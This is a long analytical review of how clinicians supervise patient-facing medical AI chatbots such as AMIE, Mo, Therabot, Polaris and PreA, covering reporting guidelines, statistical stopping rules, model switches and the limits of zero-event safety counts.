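DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first live tests of AI systems that support clinical decisions. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, credits it to Vasey and colleagues, who consulted 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. The DECIDE-AI checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and ten generic ones. Under the checklist, researchers should include key safety endpoints in the abstract. In the body of the paper, they should report any harm to patients and explain how they defined and identified significant errors, how often these occurred and whether anyone could correct them. If they changed the system during the study, they should give the date, the reason and any change in outcomes afterwards.

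For later stages, the SPIRIT-AI guideline covers trial protocols and CONSORT-AI covers reports of finished randomized trials. Both require researchers to name the version of the algorithm and either analyze its errors or justify not doing so. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* argues that researchers should document early on how clinicians review and override a system's recommendations, rather than wait until they have established its accuracy. The same reasoning applies to a safety supervisor's corrections.

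Brodeur and colleagues followed a different guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, which is for studies that develop or evaluate large language models. Its checklist covers data, prompts, model versions and performance, but has no item for adverse events. Judged by DECIDE-AI, the preprint explains well how supervisors were to identify danger. It also gives the timing and reason for its one change of model, but does not report whether outcomes changed afterwards. The registry entry, as Syfrah reproduces it, includes a plan to describe the type of error behind each safety interruption, but no such plan for errors that a supervisor let pass.

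This is still fairly thorough by the standards of the field, since a physician in Boston watched every chat. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 11 studies. Only two planned structured monitoring of adverse events, mostly by asking patients about side effects, and none reported how often clinicians overrode the AI. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the protocol for another review, points out that guidelines require researchers to mention error analysis, but that there is little agreement on how to do it or which harms to look for.

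### A numerical stopping rule

Even with a planned pause, reviewers still have to decide how many problems are too many. A study team can set that limit beforehand. For example, it might accept serious interventions in 2% of conversations, and stop recruitment once there have been so many that, if the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing at least that many would be below 5%.

For ten patients, the chance of no event is 0.98^10, or 81.7%. The chance of exactly one is 10 × 0.02 × 0.98^9, or 16.7%. That leaves 1.6% for two or more, so the study stops at two events. The same calculation for 50 and 100 patients gives the other thresholds.

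| Patients so far | Expected events at 2% | Events that stop the study | Chance of that many or more | Chance with one event fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 2 | 6 | 1.5% | 5.1% |

Five events in 100 patients would narrowly miss the cutoff, which shows how arbitrary any such cutoff is. In a study that ends at 100 patients, the last threshold also comes too late to protect any of them, so it can only inform a decision about the next study.

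With zero safety stops, the Boston study would have passed all three checks. If every supervisor remark had counted as an event, the six or so remarks in the Lancet version would have reached the final threshold, though most people would not call correcting a date a serious intervention. The team would have to define what counts as an event before choosing the threshold.

### Why repeated checks need a correction

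Each check adds to the chance of stopping a study whose true rate is acceptable. With the thresholds above, the chance of a false alarm is 1.6% at the first check and rises to 3.1% by the second and 3.9% by the third. The total stays below 5% only because events come in whole numbers, which makes each threshold stricter than it needs to be.

More frequent checks use up that margin. If the team applied the same 5% cutoff after every patient, a single event in the first two patients would stop the study, and the chance of a false alarm by the hundredth patient would be about 14%.

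Statisticians correct for this with sequential boundaries, which are thresholds chosen to keep the total risk of a false alarm across all checks below a set limit. One approach, associated with the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses the same stricter cutoff at every check. In this example, with checks after every patient, lowering the cutoff from 5% to 1.5% reduces the total risk to about 4%. The drawback is that the thresholds at 10, 50 and 100 patients rise from 2, 4 and 6 events to 3, 5 and 7.

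Another common design, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early on and less towards the end. It suits trials of benefit, where promising early results may be due to chance. It is poorly suited to safety monitoring because it makes stopping hardest when the researchers know least about the system.

A rule that rarely stops a safe system may also fail to stop a dangerous one. The next table gives the chance that the original three-check rule has halted the study by each point.

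| True rate of serious interventions | After 10 patients | By 50 patients | By 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 9% | 27% | 45% |
| 10% | 26% | 77% | 95% |

A system with two and a half times the acceptable rate would more often than not finish the study without triggering the rule. The 5% limit on false alarms comes from trials in which stopping can mean abandoning a useful drug. A safety pause in a chatbot study is much less serious, perhaps a week of reading transcripts, so the team could reasonably tolerate more false alarms. Pausing after a single event among the first ten patients would carry an 18% chance of an unnecessary pause, but it would raise the chance of catching a system with a 10% rate within those ten patients from 26% to 65%.

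The number of failures shouldn't be the only trigger for a pause. If an agent tells a man having a heart attack to wait for his appointment, that one case should be enough. Software differs from a drug in that the same instructions run in every chat, so one transcript can show that the agent has no way of handling a certain kind of answer. The researchers can then have simulated patients give that answer to see how often the failure recurs.

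### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash

After 50 completed encounters, AMIE was responding slowly because the research infrastructure was short of computing power. The team switched the underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reduced the delay. Brodeur and colleagues write that they expected "only minimal" degradation in performance.

That prediction may well be right, but the preprint does not compare AMIE's performance on the two models or report results for each model separately. The preprint does break down diagnostic accuracy by how doctors had reached the final diagnosis, so a breakdown by model would have been easy to add.

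Comparing the two models' results would not have proved much, however. With about 49 patients per model and accuracy near the overall 90%, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so a drop from 94% to 86% could be due to chance. The two groups of patients also came at different times of year, and the team doubled the payment to participants midway through the study, so a difference could have come from the patients instead of the model. The comparison is even weaker for safety stops, because zero stops in 50 patients is consistent with a higher true rate than zero in 100.

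The switch also had a safety benefit because it made replies faster. A patient who waits a long time for a reply may give up or type the answer again, and a supervisor can't easily tell a slow answer from a crashed program. More computing power would have fixed the delays without a change of model, but the team may not have had that option.

Pooling the two halves can hide a problem with the second model. If the first 50 patients had no serious interventions and the next 50 had four, the pooled count of four in 100 would be below the threshold of six. But the second model's own count, four in 50, would be enough to stop the study. A study with a numerical stopping rule should therefore restart the count when the model changes, and keep the pooled count only as a check on the whole arrangement.

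### Should a new model trigger a new pause?

The safety pause covered only chats that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it was meant to show whether supervision worked before more patients took part, the same question arose when the model changed. The team had refined AMIE's instructions through repeated trials, and another model can respond to them differently, for example by skipping a question that the first model always asked.

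The supervisors would also have carried over to Flash whatever confidence they had gained from 50 uneventful chats, whether or not that confidence was warranted. If Flash had new weaknesses, supervisors were least likely to look for them just after the switch.

There are reasonable arguments against a second pause. The two models belong to the same family, and a physician still watched every chat. That supervision limits the harm a bad switch could do, a protection patients would lack if they used AMIE alone. Recruitment was also already slower than planned, and a team that halted the study for every adjustment might never finish it, or might put off useful fixes to avoid the paperwork.

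A short review of the first chats on the new model seems worthwhile. The study completed 100 chats in about eight months, or roughly three a week, so ten chats on the new model would have taken about three weeks. Staff could have read each transcript within a day or two while recruitment continued, and closed recruitment only if they found a problem. The main drawback would have been the extra work for staff.

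A protocol can specify the response to each kind of change before the study starts. Moving the same model to a faster server needs a technical test. A new model, or new instructions about which questions to ask, can change what patients read, so it needs testing on simulated cases first and a review of the first live chats afterwards. An urgent fix for a dangerous fault should go in immediately and be reviewed afterwards. US regulators already let makers of AI medical devices agree on a similar plan in advance, called a predetermined change control plan.

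Such a plan works only if the researchers know which model produced each chat. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the study should fix an exact version where possible and record it with every transcript. Registries offer little help in identifying the version. The Boston entry describes AMIE only as "an AI system for having clinical conversations with patients", which applies to the system both before and after the switch.

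### What carries over to later models

Google has since released successors to both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Schaekermann announced the Lancet paper in October 2026, about 11 months after the last chats. A clinic that adopted AMIE now would almost certainly use a model that no patient in the study had talked to.

Much of the evidence about the clinic should still apply after the model changes, because it depends little on which model writes the messages. Patients will still struggle with logins and screen-sharing, some will bring a different problem from the one they booked for, and busy doctors will miss transcripts that arrive by email. The stopping criteria and the debrief also carry over, as procedures that a hospital has shown it can run.

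Evidence about what AMIE writes applies less well to newer models. These are generally more capable, so the average quality of the diagnoses is unlikely to fall. But safety depends on particular failures, which may not become less common as average quality improves. A model that is better at finding rare diseases might list more alarming ones, which could frighten more patients. If a model reassures patients more readily, it might frighten fewer of them but undertriage more. The number of safety stops in the Boston study is weak evidence about either risk, because no emergencies occurred with any model.

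Before a new model reaches patients, researchers could get some of the missing evidence by running the old and new versions through the same set of simulated emergencies. Suppose that both versions undertriage 5% of cases. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than three percentage points with a one-sided 5% test, the team would need roughly 650 cases per version. No clinic could recruit that many real emergencies for a software update, but researchers could simulate them in days. Replaying the old Boston transcripts would be less useful, because a new model will ask questions that the original patients never answered.

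Only Google and its partners can currently run this comparison on AMIE itself. Brodeur and colleagues did not release the code or prompts, partly because of the risks of unmonitored medical use. That precaution is reasonable, but it means outside researchers can test a newer Gemini model but not how AMIE would behave when built on it.

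## Other forms of clinician oversight

A physician who follows every chat live can look after only one patient at a time. Other teams have tried arrangements that need less of a clinician's attention. In these, clinicians read the agent's messages after the patient does, approve its advice before the patient sees it, or join only when software alerts them. The mistakes that can reach the patient differ with each arrangement.

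### Rapid review of each reply: Mo

Alan, a health and insurance company based in Paris, runs a chat service where members can ask a doctor medical questions. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot that asks about the problem and recommends what to do. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alan's general practitioners (GPs) supervised Mo's conversations with real patients.

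Mo's replies go straight to the patient. The GP assigned to the chat then has 15 minutes to give each reply one of four ratings. The lowest rating hides the message from the patient and requires the GP to take over. The GP can also stop Mo at any time, even while it is writing, and can contact the patient directly in urgent cases. After the chat between Mo and the patient ends, the GP reads all of it and must check in with the patient to confirm or correct the advice.

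The median reply took 0.2 minutes when Mo was involved, patients answered in a median of 1.1 minutes, and Mo sent about four messages per chat. At that pace, a patient could finish the whole chat in five or six minutes, well before the GP's first rating was due at 15 minutes. GPs may often have reacted sooner, but Lizée and colleagues report response times only for the chat, not for the reviews.

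Patients have therefore often read a message before the GP hides it. The check-in is probably the stronger protection, because it follows every chat and still works if the GP was slow to react. It comes too late only if the patient has already acted on the advice, for instance by taking another dose of a painkiller.

The study ran for three weeks in autumn 2024. Patients started 1,566 chats while Mo was active, and the system ruled out 640 because they concerned insurance or paperwork or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to 474 of the remaining patients, about half, chosen at random. Of these, 340 accepted and 298 completed a chat. Their average age was 33 and none was older than 63, so the study included few older patients with long medication lists, the group whose chats took so long in Boston.

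GPs rated 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively and 45 (3.6%) as poor, and they hid three (0.2%). These total about 99%, so a few messages may have gone unrated. Reviewing the completed chats, GPs rated 95% as good or excellent and found no inaccuracies in 95%. One chat contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies, although no GP considered any chat dangerous overall. The overall rating probably reflects the supervision as well as Mo, because a GP who has just corrected a dangerous statement may feel the chat ended well.

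Lizée and colleagues report that the three hidden messages did no harm. But the study relied on patient and GP ratings, with no later review of medical records like the one in Boston, so it could have missed harm that appeared after the check-in. It is also unclear whether a chat still counted as complete after a GP took over. If it didn't, the chats with hidden messages are missing from the overall ratings.

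The GPs were rating chats they were responsible for, and five of the paper's six authors were Alan employees with stock options. Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who were not (4.58 out of 5, against 4.42). But only 17% of them gave a rating, and their experience included the GP's check-in.

### Monitoring messages after sending: Therabot

Therabot is a chatbot that treats mental illness through conversation but is not designed to diagnose it. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College counted how often staff had to step in during its trial and published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025.

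CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research center, describes a trial that enrolled 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 of them used Therabot through a smartphone app. The comparison group was on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

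Nicholas Jacobson, one of the trial's researchers, personally monitored all the messages for problematic replies, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial combined automatic and human oversight, and that a clinician could take over a conversation within minutes. Participants still read each reply before anyone had checked it. Because one person can't monitor messages around the clock, a bad reply sent overnight could go uncorrected until morning unless the automatic checks caught it.

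CTBH reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. Together, that is roughly one contact for every four users, though some may have needed several.

The 15 safety contacts mainly reflect who was in the trial, because a participant with severe depression may write about suicide however well the chatbot behaves. The 13 corrections were for Therabot's own mistakes, which included giving medical advice. If a study reported only the total of 28, readers could not tell whether the chatbot was risky or the patients were very ill.

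Having clinicians read messages afterwards suits therapy better than diagnosis. Someone in treatment comes back to the app, so a correction the next day can still change what they believe or do, but a person who asks a diagnostic agent about chest pain may decide what to do as soon as the chat ends. MedPath reports that, even for therapy, Heinz stressed that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously.

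### Approval before advice: guardrailed AMIE

A physician can keep bad advice from reaching a patient by checking it first. Vedadi and colleagues built guardrailed AMIE for this purpose. This version of AMIE interviews the patient but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician, who can review the case later. They define individual advice as a diagnosis for this patient or a recommendation about what this patient should do, such as having a test or changing a medicine.

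Guardrailed AMIE first takes a history and then asks questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, which it doesn't share with the patient. It ends by summarizing what the patient has said, inviting corrections and telling the patient that a physician will receive the transcript. A second program checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite it up to three times. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

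After the interview, the system writes a clinical note in the format doctors commonly use, covering what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician reviews the transcript, note and draft message side by side on a screen that the researchers designed with the help of ten physicians. The physician can edit the note and message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

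The researchers tested the arrangement in 60 scenarios with patient actors. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career primary care doctors interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview.

| Share of the 60 scenarios | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
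|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Physician's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The clinicians in the table were working by text, without training, under a rule that doctors in particular are not used to, so the table doesn't show that AMIE is better than them in practice. The first row also depends on one rater's judgment in each case. When three raters labeled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE dialogues, they agreed only 80% of the time on what counted as individual advice.

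Approval gives a physician control over what the patient reads, but it doesn't guarantee better advice. The most surprising results are in the last row, where the physicians' edits improved guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. Independent evaluators also thought the physicians had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of this may be regression to the mean, since a list of diagnoses that is already good has more room to get worse. They also point out that the physicians had no special training for the task. The physicians did better with factual errors. AMIE's confabulation rate (how often it made up or misremembered details) was 12.5%. In one case, it missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore considered gallbladder inflammation less likely. The physicians consistently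 corrected such mistakes and often added advice to seek more urgent care.

A physician who reviews a finished patient interview can't easily fill its gaps. Each scenario came with ten red-flag questions, and guardrailed AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% in the two human groups. A good clinician wouldn't ask all ten, but if a missing question matters, the physician has to notice that it is missing and arrange another consultation, which happened in only four of the 60 cases. In interviews, some physicians said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient.

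Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a complete text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study, so differences between the studies may account for some of the gap. The physicians also found reviewing tiring, probably in part because AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes.

The test used actors, whose condition doesn't worsen, so it couldn't show what happens to real patients while they wait. A patient with chest pain might finish the interview and hear nothing until a physician reaches the case. Taken literally, the ban on individual advice even prevents the system from telling that patient to call an ambulance. A clinic would need an exception that lets the system give emergency warnings before a physician approves its diagnoses, and an alarm that moves urgent cases to the front of the queue.

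Physician approval would probably have helped the Boston patient who became anxious after AMIE listed cancer, because a physician could have reworded the message or phoned first. K Health, a virtual clinic that Vedadi and colleagues describe, already uses a similar arrangement in ordinary care. A chatbot conducts the first interview and suggests diagnoses and treatments. Licensed clinicians then review the transcript and deal with the patient themselves, and a physician must explicitly review every prescription before the patient receives it.

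### Handover to a nurse: Polaris

The American company Hippocratic AI built Polaris to talk to patients by phone about non-diagnostic matters, such as whether they are taking their medicines as prescribed. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes a main language model that conducts the call and several specialist models that supply it with information on topics such as drug doses and laboratory results. No clinician has to listen in, and software decides when to transfer the call to a nurse.

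A symptom detector checks the conversation at every turn. It has to distinguish a patient whose neck hurts from one who calls a problem at work "a pain in the neck". If it detects a relevant symptom, the main model asks a fixed set of follow-up questions, and another model tracks which answers are missing. Once the information is complete, a third model decides whether a nurse should take over. An extreme reading, such as a blood pressure of 190, can also trigger this decision.

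Anything Polaris says before the transfer reaches the patient unchecked. If the detector misses a symptom, no nurse hears about it during the call, though the patient's care team can read the transcript later. The follow-up questions make sense for a sore neck, but they take time, and a patient with sudden weakness on one side should reach a human before answering all of them.

More than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians tested Polaris by posing as patients in over 3,475 calls. They then rated the harm its advice could have caused. Some of the nurses also had similar calls with human nurses and rated those calls in the same way.

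| Worst possible result of the advice | Polaris, rated by nurses | Polaris, rated by physicians | Human nurses, rated by nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing incorrect | 96.94% | 96.20% | 81.16% |
| Incorrect but harmless | 1.74% | 2.19% | 14.72% |
| Minor harm | 1.28% | 1.46% | 4.12% |
| Severe harm | 0.04% | 0.15% | 0% |
| Death | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two percentages for severe harm probably represent one call each. Only 60 testers were assigned to the comparison calls with human nurses, too few to reveal such a rare event, so the nurses' zero is not evidence that they are safer in this respect.

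These ratings cover Polaris's advice but not its handovers to nurses. Mukherjee and colleagues separately tested the specialist models for medicines, laboratory values, diet, hospital policy and privacy, but not the models that decide when to call a nurse. The results therefore give little indication of how often Polaris would have failed to transfer a patient who needed help, which is the main safety question for this design.

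*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a later version of Polaris in regular use. This version has more than thirty "supervisor" models, including some that check for overdoses and some that determine whether a high-risk case needs escalation. It can also pause to verify information before a sensitive action. The supervisors are all software, so whether a patient reaches a human still depends on an automatic decision.

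A chatbot can also pass questions it can't answer to clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India and sends those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This helps only when the chatbot detects that it can't answer, and the chatbots that undertriaged psychiatric emergencies were confident in their wrong answers.

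### A report just before the visit: PreA

The Chinese trial of PreA, the chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, had even less supervision during the chat. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA on a phone. The specialist read its report just before the consultation, according to *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The report included possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading it.

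In fifteen seconds a doctor can pick up the main complaint and a suggested diagnosis, but can hardly check a history for omissions. The main safeguard was the consultation that followed, in which the specialist could question and examine the patient. Patients of the participating doctors waited only about 34 minutes on average, whereas a patient in Boston could wait up to five days after the chat. The researchers also excluded people with psychological disorders and told participants not to treat the results as direct guidance for their care.

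In one group, a medical assistant guided patients through PreA and offered technical support. Their results were similar to those of patients who used it alone, and the researchers concluded that PreA can operate autonomously. The comparison suggests that most patients can manage the chatbot without help, which is useful for a busy hospital, but it doesn't test whether they would be safe without a clinician.

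Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, makes a related criticism of the PreA trial, which did not assess adverse events and had no safety outcome counting how often PreA missed an important finding, invented one or misled the specialist. Basu recommends sending uncertain cases to clinicians, and argues that similar results with and without an assistant are not enough to show that autonomous use is safe.

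A companion trial went further and left the checking of replies to software. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called P&P Care with 2,113 people across 11 Chinese provinces. Every reply had to pass a safety filter and a check for made-up statements. If a reply failed, the system tried again up to three times, then used a substitute. The consent form warned participants not to manage a disease on the chatbot's advice without a clinician's oversight.

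Li and colleagues report that automatic and human evaluation found every reply safe and free of made-up statements. A perfect score across more than 2,000 conversations is hard to interpret, especially since physicians regularly found errors in the much smaller set of notes from guardrailed AMIE. The automatic check for made-up statements looks for contradictions between several answers from the same model, so it would miss a mistake that the model repeats each time.

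### Why intervention rates can't be ranked

Supervisors in the Boston study stopped none of the 114 chats. GPs at Alan hid 0.2% of the messages from its chatbot, Mo, and Therabot's staff corrected 13 replies among 106 users. Physicians reviewing guardrailed AMIE saw a clinically significant reason to edit 37% of its messages to patients. Guardrailed AMIE would look the most dangerous by these numbers, although it was the only one of the four systems designed to withhold all individual advice from patients until a physician approved it.

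The numbers differ partly because the studies counted different things. Suppose a chatbot holds 100 chats and sends four messages in each. Ten of the chats contain one mistake each, and one of these mistakes is dangerous while the other nine are minor. Clinicians notice all ten.

- A live supervisor who stops only dangerous chats intervenes in 1% of chats.
- A GP who hides only dangerous messages intervenes in 0.25% of messages.
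- A physician who approves each chat's advice and corrects every mistake intervenes in 10% of chats.
- A system that calls a nurse only for worrying symptoms may not intervene at all.

The chatbot is equally safe or unsafe in all four cases.

Clinicians also intervene more readily when it takes little effort. A physician can edit a draft in seconds, while a GP who hides one of Mo's messages has to take over the chat. That may be one reason the GPs rated 45 messages as poor but hid only three. Trials also define mistakes differently. Medical advice counted as an inappropriate reply from Therabot, but Mo is meant to give it.

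Even if studies used the same definitions, chance could explain a difference between the smaller numbers. If Mo's three hidden messages came from different chats, GPs hid a message in about 0.9% of the 340 chats that patients started with Mo. At that rate, a study of 114 chats would have no such event about 36% of the time. A low rate can also mean that clinicians overlooked mistakes.

A fairer comparison would test each arrangement on the same flawed conversations and measure how long each mistake went uncorrected after the patient read it. No study has done this for the designs described here, but they can already be compared on when clinicians are involved and how much is required of them.

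| Arrangement | When a clinician sees the agent's words | What can reach the patient first | Delay for the patient | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision (Boston) | At the same moment as the patient | Any message, until the supervisor speaks | None during the chat, but a supervisor must be free | One physician for the whole chat and debrief |
| Rapid review (Mo) | Up to 15 minutes after sending | Any message, possibly the whole chat | Little during the chat | A rating for each message, a full review and a check-in |
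| Monitoring after sending (Therabot) | After the patient has read the message | Any message | None | One researcher monitored all messages |
| Approval first (guardrailed AMIE) | After the interview, before any advice | Advice that slips past the automatic check | Advice waits for a physician | About 60% of a full text consultation |
| Handover (Polaris) | After a transfer, or later in the transcript | Everything said before the transfer | Follow-up questions, then any wait for a nurse | Mainly transferred calls |
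| Report before the visit (PreA) | Just before the consultation | Anything in the chat | The usual wait for the specialist | About 15 seconds, plus the consultation |

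## What the supervisors did and what zero stops can show

The supervisors in Boston ended none of the 100 completed conversations for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to a few. These small interventions are better evidence of AMIE's weaknesses than the absence of safety stops, because each time a physician thought the patient needed something AMIE had not provided.

### The three remarks in the preprint

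Supervisors debriefed every patient and could correct anything, but the preprint lists only three occasions when a supervisor commented, either during the chat or at the end. In one, the supervisor asked about the patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

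The patient with the possible emergency turned out not to have it, so they would probably have been fine without the supervisor's questions. But the supervisor couldn't know this before asking, and evidently thought AMIE had left a dangerous possibility open. To use invented rates, if AMIE did this in 1 chat in 100, 1 in 20 of those patients had the emergency, and half of those with the emergency would wait for their appointment if nobody asked, AMIE would harm about 1 patient in 4,000 (0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5). A lapse that harmed nobody in Boston could therefore harm people in a service with many thousands of users.

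The preprint doesn't name the condition or the missing question. AMIE may never have asked it, or may have asked too vaguely to satisfy the supervisor. The supervisor may also have been more cautious than necessary, which is desirable in that role.

Clearer advice on when to seek emergency care prevents harm only if the patient gets worse before the appointment and would otherwise have misjudged the new symptom and waited too long. The researchers don't report what happened to this patient. Even if the patient did get worse and reached a hospital in time, no one could tell from the medical record whether the supervisor's advice was the reason or the patient would have gone anyway.

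The surgery error was probably harmless, because the patient knew when the operation had taken place and the doctor could look it up. The error could have mattered if the new complaint was a complication of that operation, because AMIE would have asked its questions as if the surgery had not happened yet.

A language model has no clock and learns from text that ends months before anyone uses it, so it can get today's date wrong unless the program supplies the date. If that caused this error, AMIE could have repeated it with any patient who mentioned a recent date, and one extra line in its instructions giving the date might have fixed it.

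From what the preprint reports, it isn't clear that any of the three patients would have come to harm without a supervisor. The advice about emergency care was the remark most likely to have mattered.

Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, even though clinic staff had tried to keep emergencies out of the study. In interviews, the supervisors also questioned how accurately AMIE would triage urgent cases. The researchers classify this concern as one of several "hypothetical issues". That seems too dismissive, because supervisors had stepped in over possible emergencies twice in 100 chats.

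The protocol's third criterion for a safety stop covers any "potential for clinical harm", so a supervisor who read it literally could have ended both of these chats, and the study would have reported two stops instead of none. Speaking up without ending the chats was probably better for the patients, who got the missing question or advice and kept their conversations with AMIE.

### Three conversations or six

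The Lancet version seems to report more corrections than the preprint. Live Well News reports that supervisors corrected or added to "as many as six" chats, and mentions one made-up statement. The preprint does not describe any statement as made up, although the surgery date could be the statement Live Well News means.

*Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary by a physician, gives a less favorable impression. It refers to "minor hallucinations", in the plural, and to frequent additions by the supervisors. Six chats in 100 would not normally be called frequent. The figure from Live Well News is easier to use, and the article's other numbers agree with the preprint. For example, it reports that doctors found the transcript helpful in 33 of 44 visits, which matches the preprint's 75%.

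Neither account explains the difference between three and six. The researchers may have gone back to the supervisors' comments during peer review and found more corrections. They may also have started counting small additions made in the debrief. The phrase "as many as" suggests that some chats could have had more than one intervention. For example, if supervisors reported one made-up statement and five additions, they would have intervened in six chats only if no chat had both.

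By either count, at least 94 of the 100 chats needed no correction that a supervisor thought worth recording. But one count is twice the other, which matters to a hospital that wants to know how often its physicians would have to speak up. The count of zero safety stops is more reliable, because supervisors answered a survey question about safety interruptions after every chat and both versions report the same result.

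### The outcome without a supervisor

To know what harm the supervisors prevented, researchers would have to compare what happened to each patient with what would have happened if that patient had used AMIE unsupervised. Every patient in Boston had a supervisor, so the study could, at least in principle, observe any harm that occurred under supervision, but it could not observe the unsupervised outcome.

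Enrolling more patients under the same arrangement wouldn't show what would happen without supervision. A study of 10,000 supervised chats would measure the average outcome with supervision (H₁) much more precisely, but it would still contain no observations of the outcome without it (H₀).

The supervisors' three remarks allow a rough guess at the difference. They prevented harm to between 0% of patients, if none of the remarks mattered, and 3%, if all of them did. But the benefit of supervision could lie outside this range, because supervisors also influenced chats in which they made no remark. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which probably changed what they typed, and they could ask that doctor questions in the debrief.

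Supervision can also leave some patients worse off, because a supervisor might talk a patient out of a correct suggestion. Similarly, the physicians who reviewed guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses made them worse more often than better, so a physician's correction does not prove that AMIE was wrong.

Outside physicians could reduce the uncertainty by reading each transcript up to the remark, without knowing what the supervisor did next, and estimating how dangerous it would have been to leave the patient with only what AMIE had said. Their estimates would be most useful for the first two remarks, where the danger depends on medical facts that the preprint leaves out.

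They would still have to guess how the patient would have behaved. Someone who gets vague advice from a chatbot may phone the clinic, ask a relative or search online, any of which could prevent the harm. Others would take the vagueness as a sign that nothing is wrong. Only a study in which some patients chat without a live supervisor could show how common each reaction is.

### What zero in 100 rules out

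A trial can have zero stops in 100 chats even if the true rate is above zero. Suppose that every chat has the same chance p of containing an event that a supervisor would stop, and that the chats are independent. The chance of no such event in n chats is then (1 − p)^n. For 100 chats, that chance is about 13% if the true rate is 2%, just under 5% if it is 3%, and 0.6% if it is 5%.

The upper confidence limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

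p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 chats, the limit is 3.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of chats gives almost the same answer. This shortcut, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Counts above zero have a lower limit as well as an upper one. For three remarks in 100 chats, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more remarks would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The table applies these methods to the Boston counts.

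| What the study counted | Result | Rates compatible with it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stops, all completed chats | 0 of 100 | Up to 3.0% |
| Safety stops, each Gemini model separately | 0 of 50 | Up to 5.8% |
| Safety stops, pilot | 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| Supervisor remarks, preprint | 3 of 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Chats corrected or added to, Lancet version | 6 of 100 at most | 2.2% to 12.6%, if all six count |

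The true share of AMIE's chats that need stopping may be far below 3.0%, and the data fit a rate near zero better than any other. But they are consistent with both a rate of one in 50 chats and a rate of one in 5,000.

The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study. If all of those patients had talked to AMIE first, about 43 chats would have needed stopping at a rate of 3.0%, and most likely none at a rate of 1 in 5,000. The real number could also be higher than 43, because the patients outside the study included people with the kinds of problem it had excluded.

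Whether 3.0% is low enough depends on the event. Most clinics could probably accept a system that distresses one patient in 50 if a doctor sees that patient soon afterwards, but nobody would accept one that tells one patient in 50 to ignore a heart attack. The four stopping criteria count these events together, so the 3.0% limit covers each type but gives no separate estimate for the most serious.

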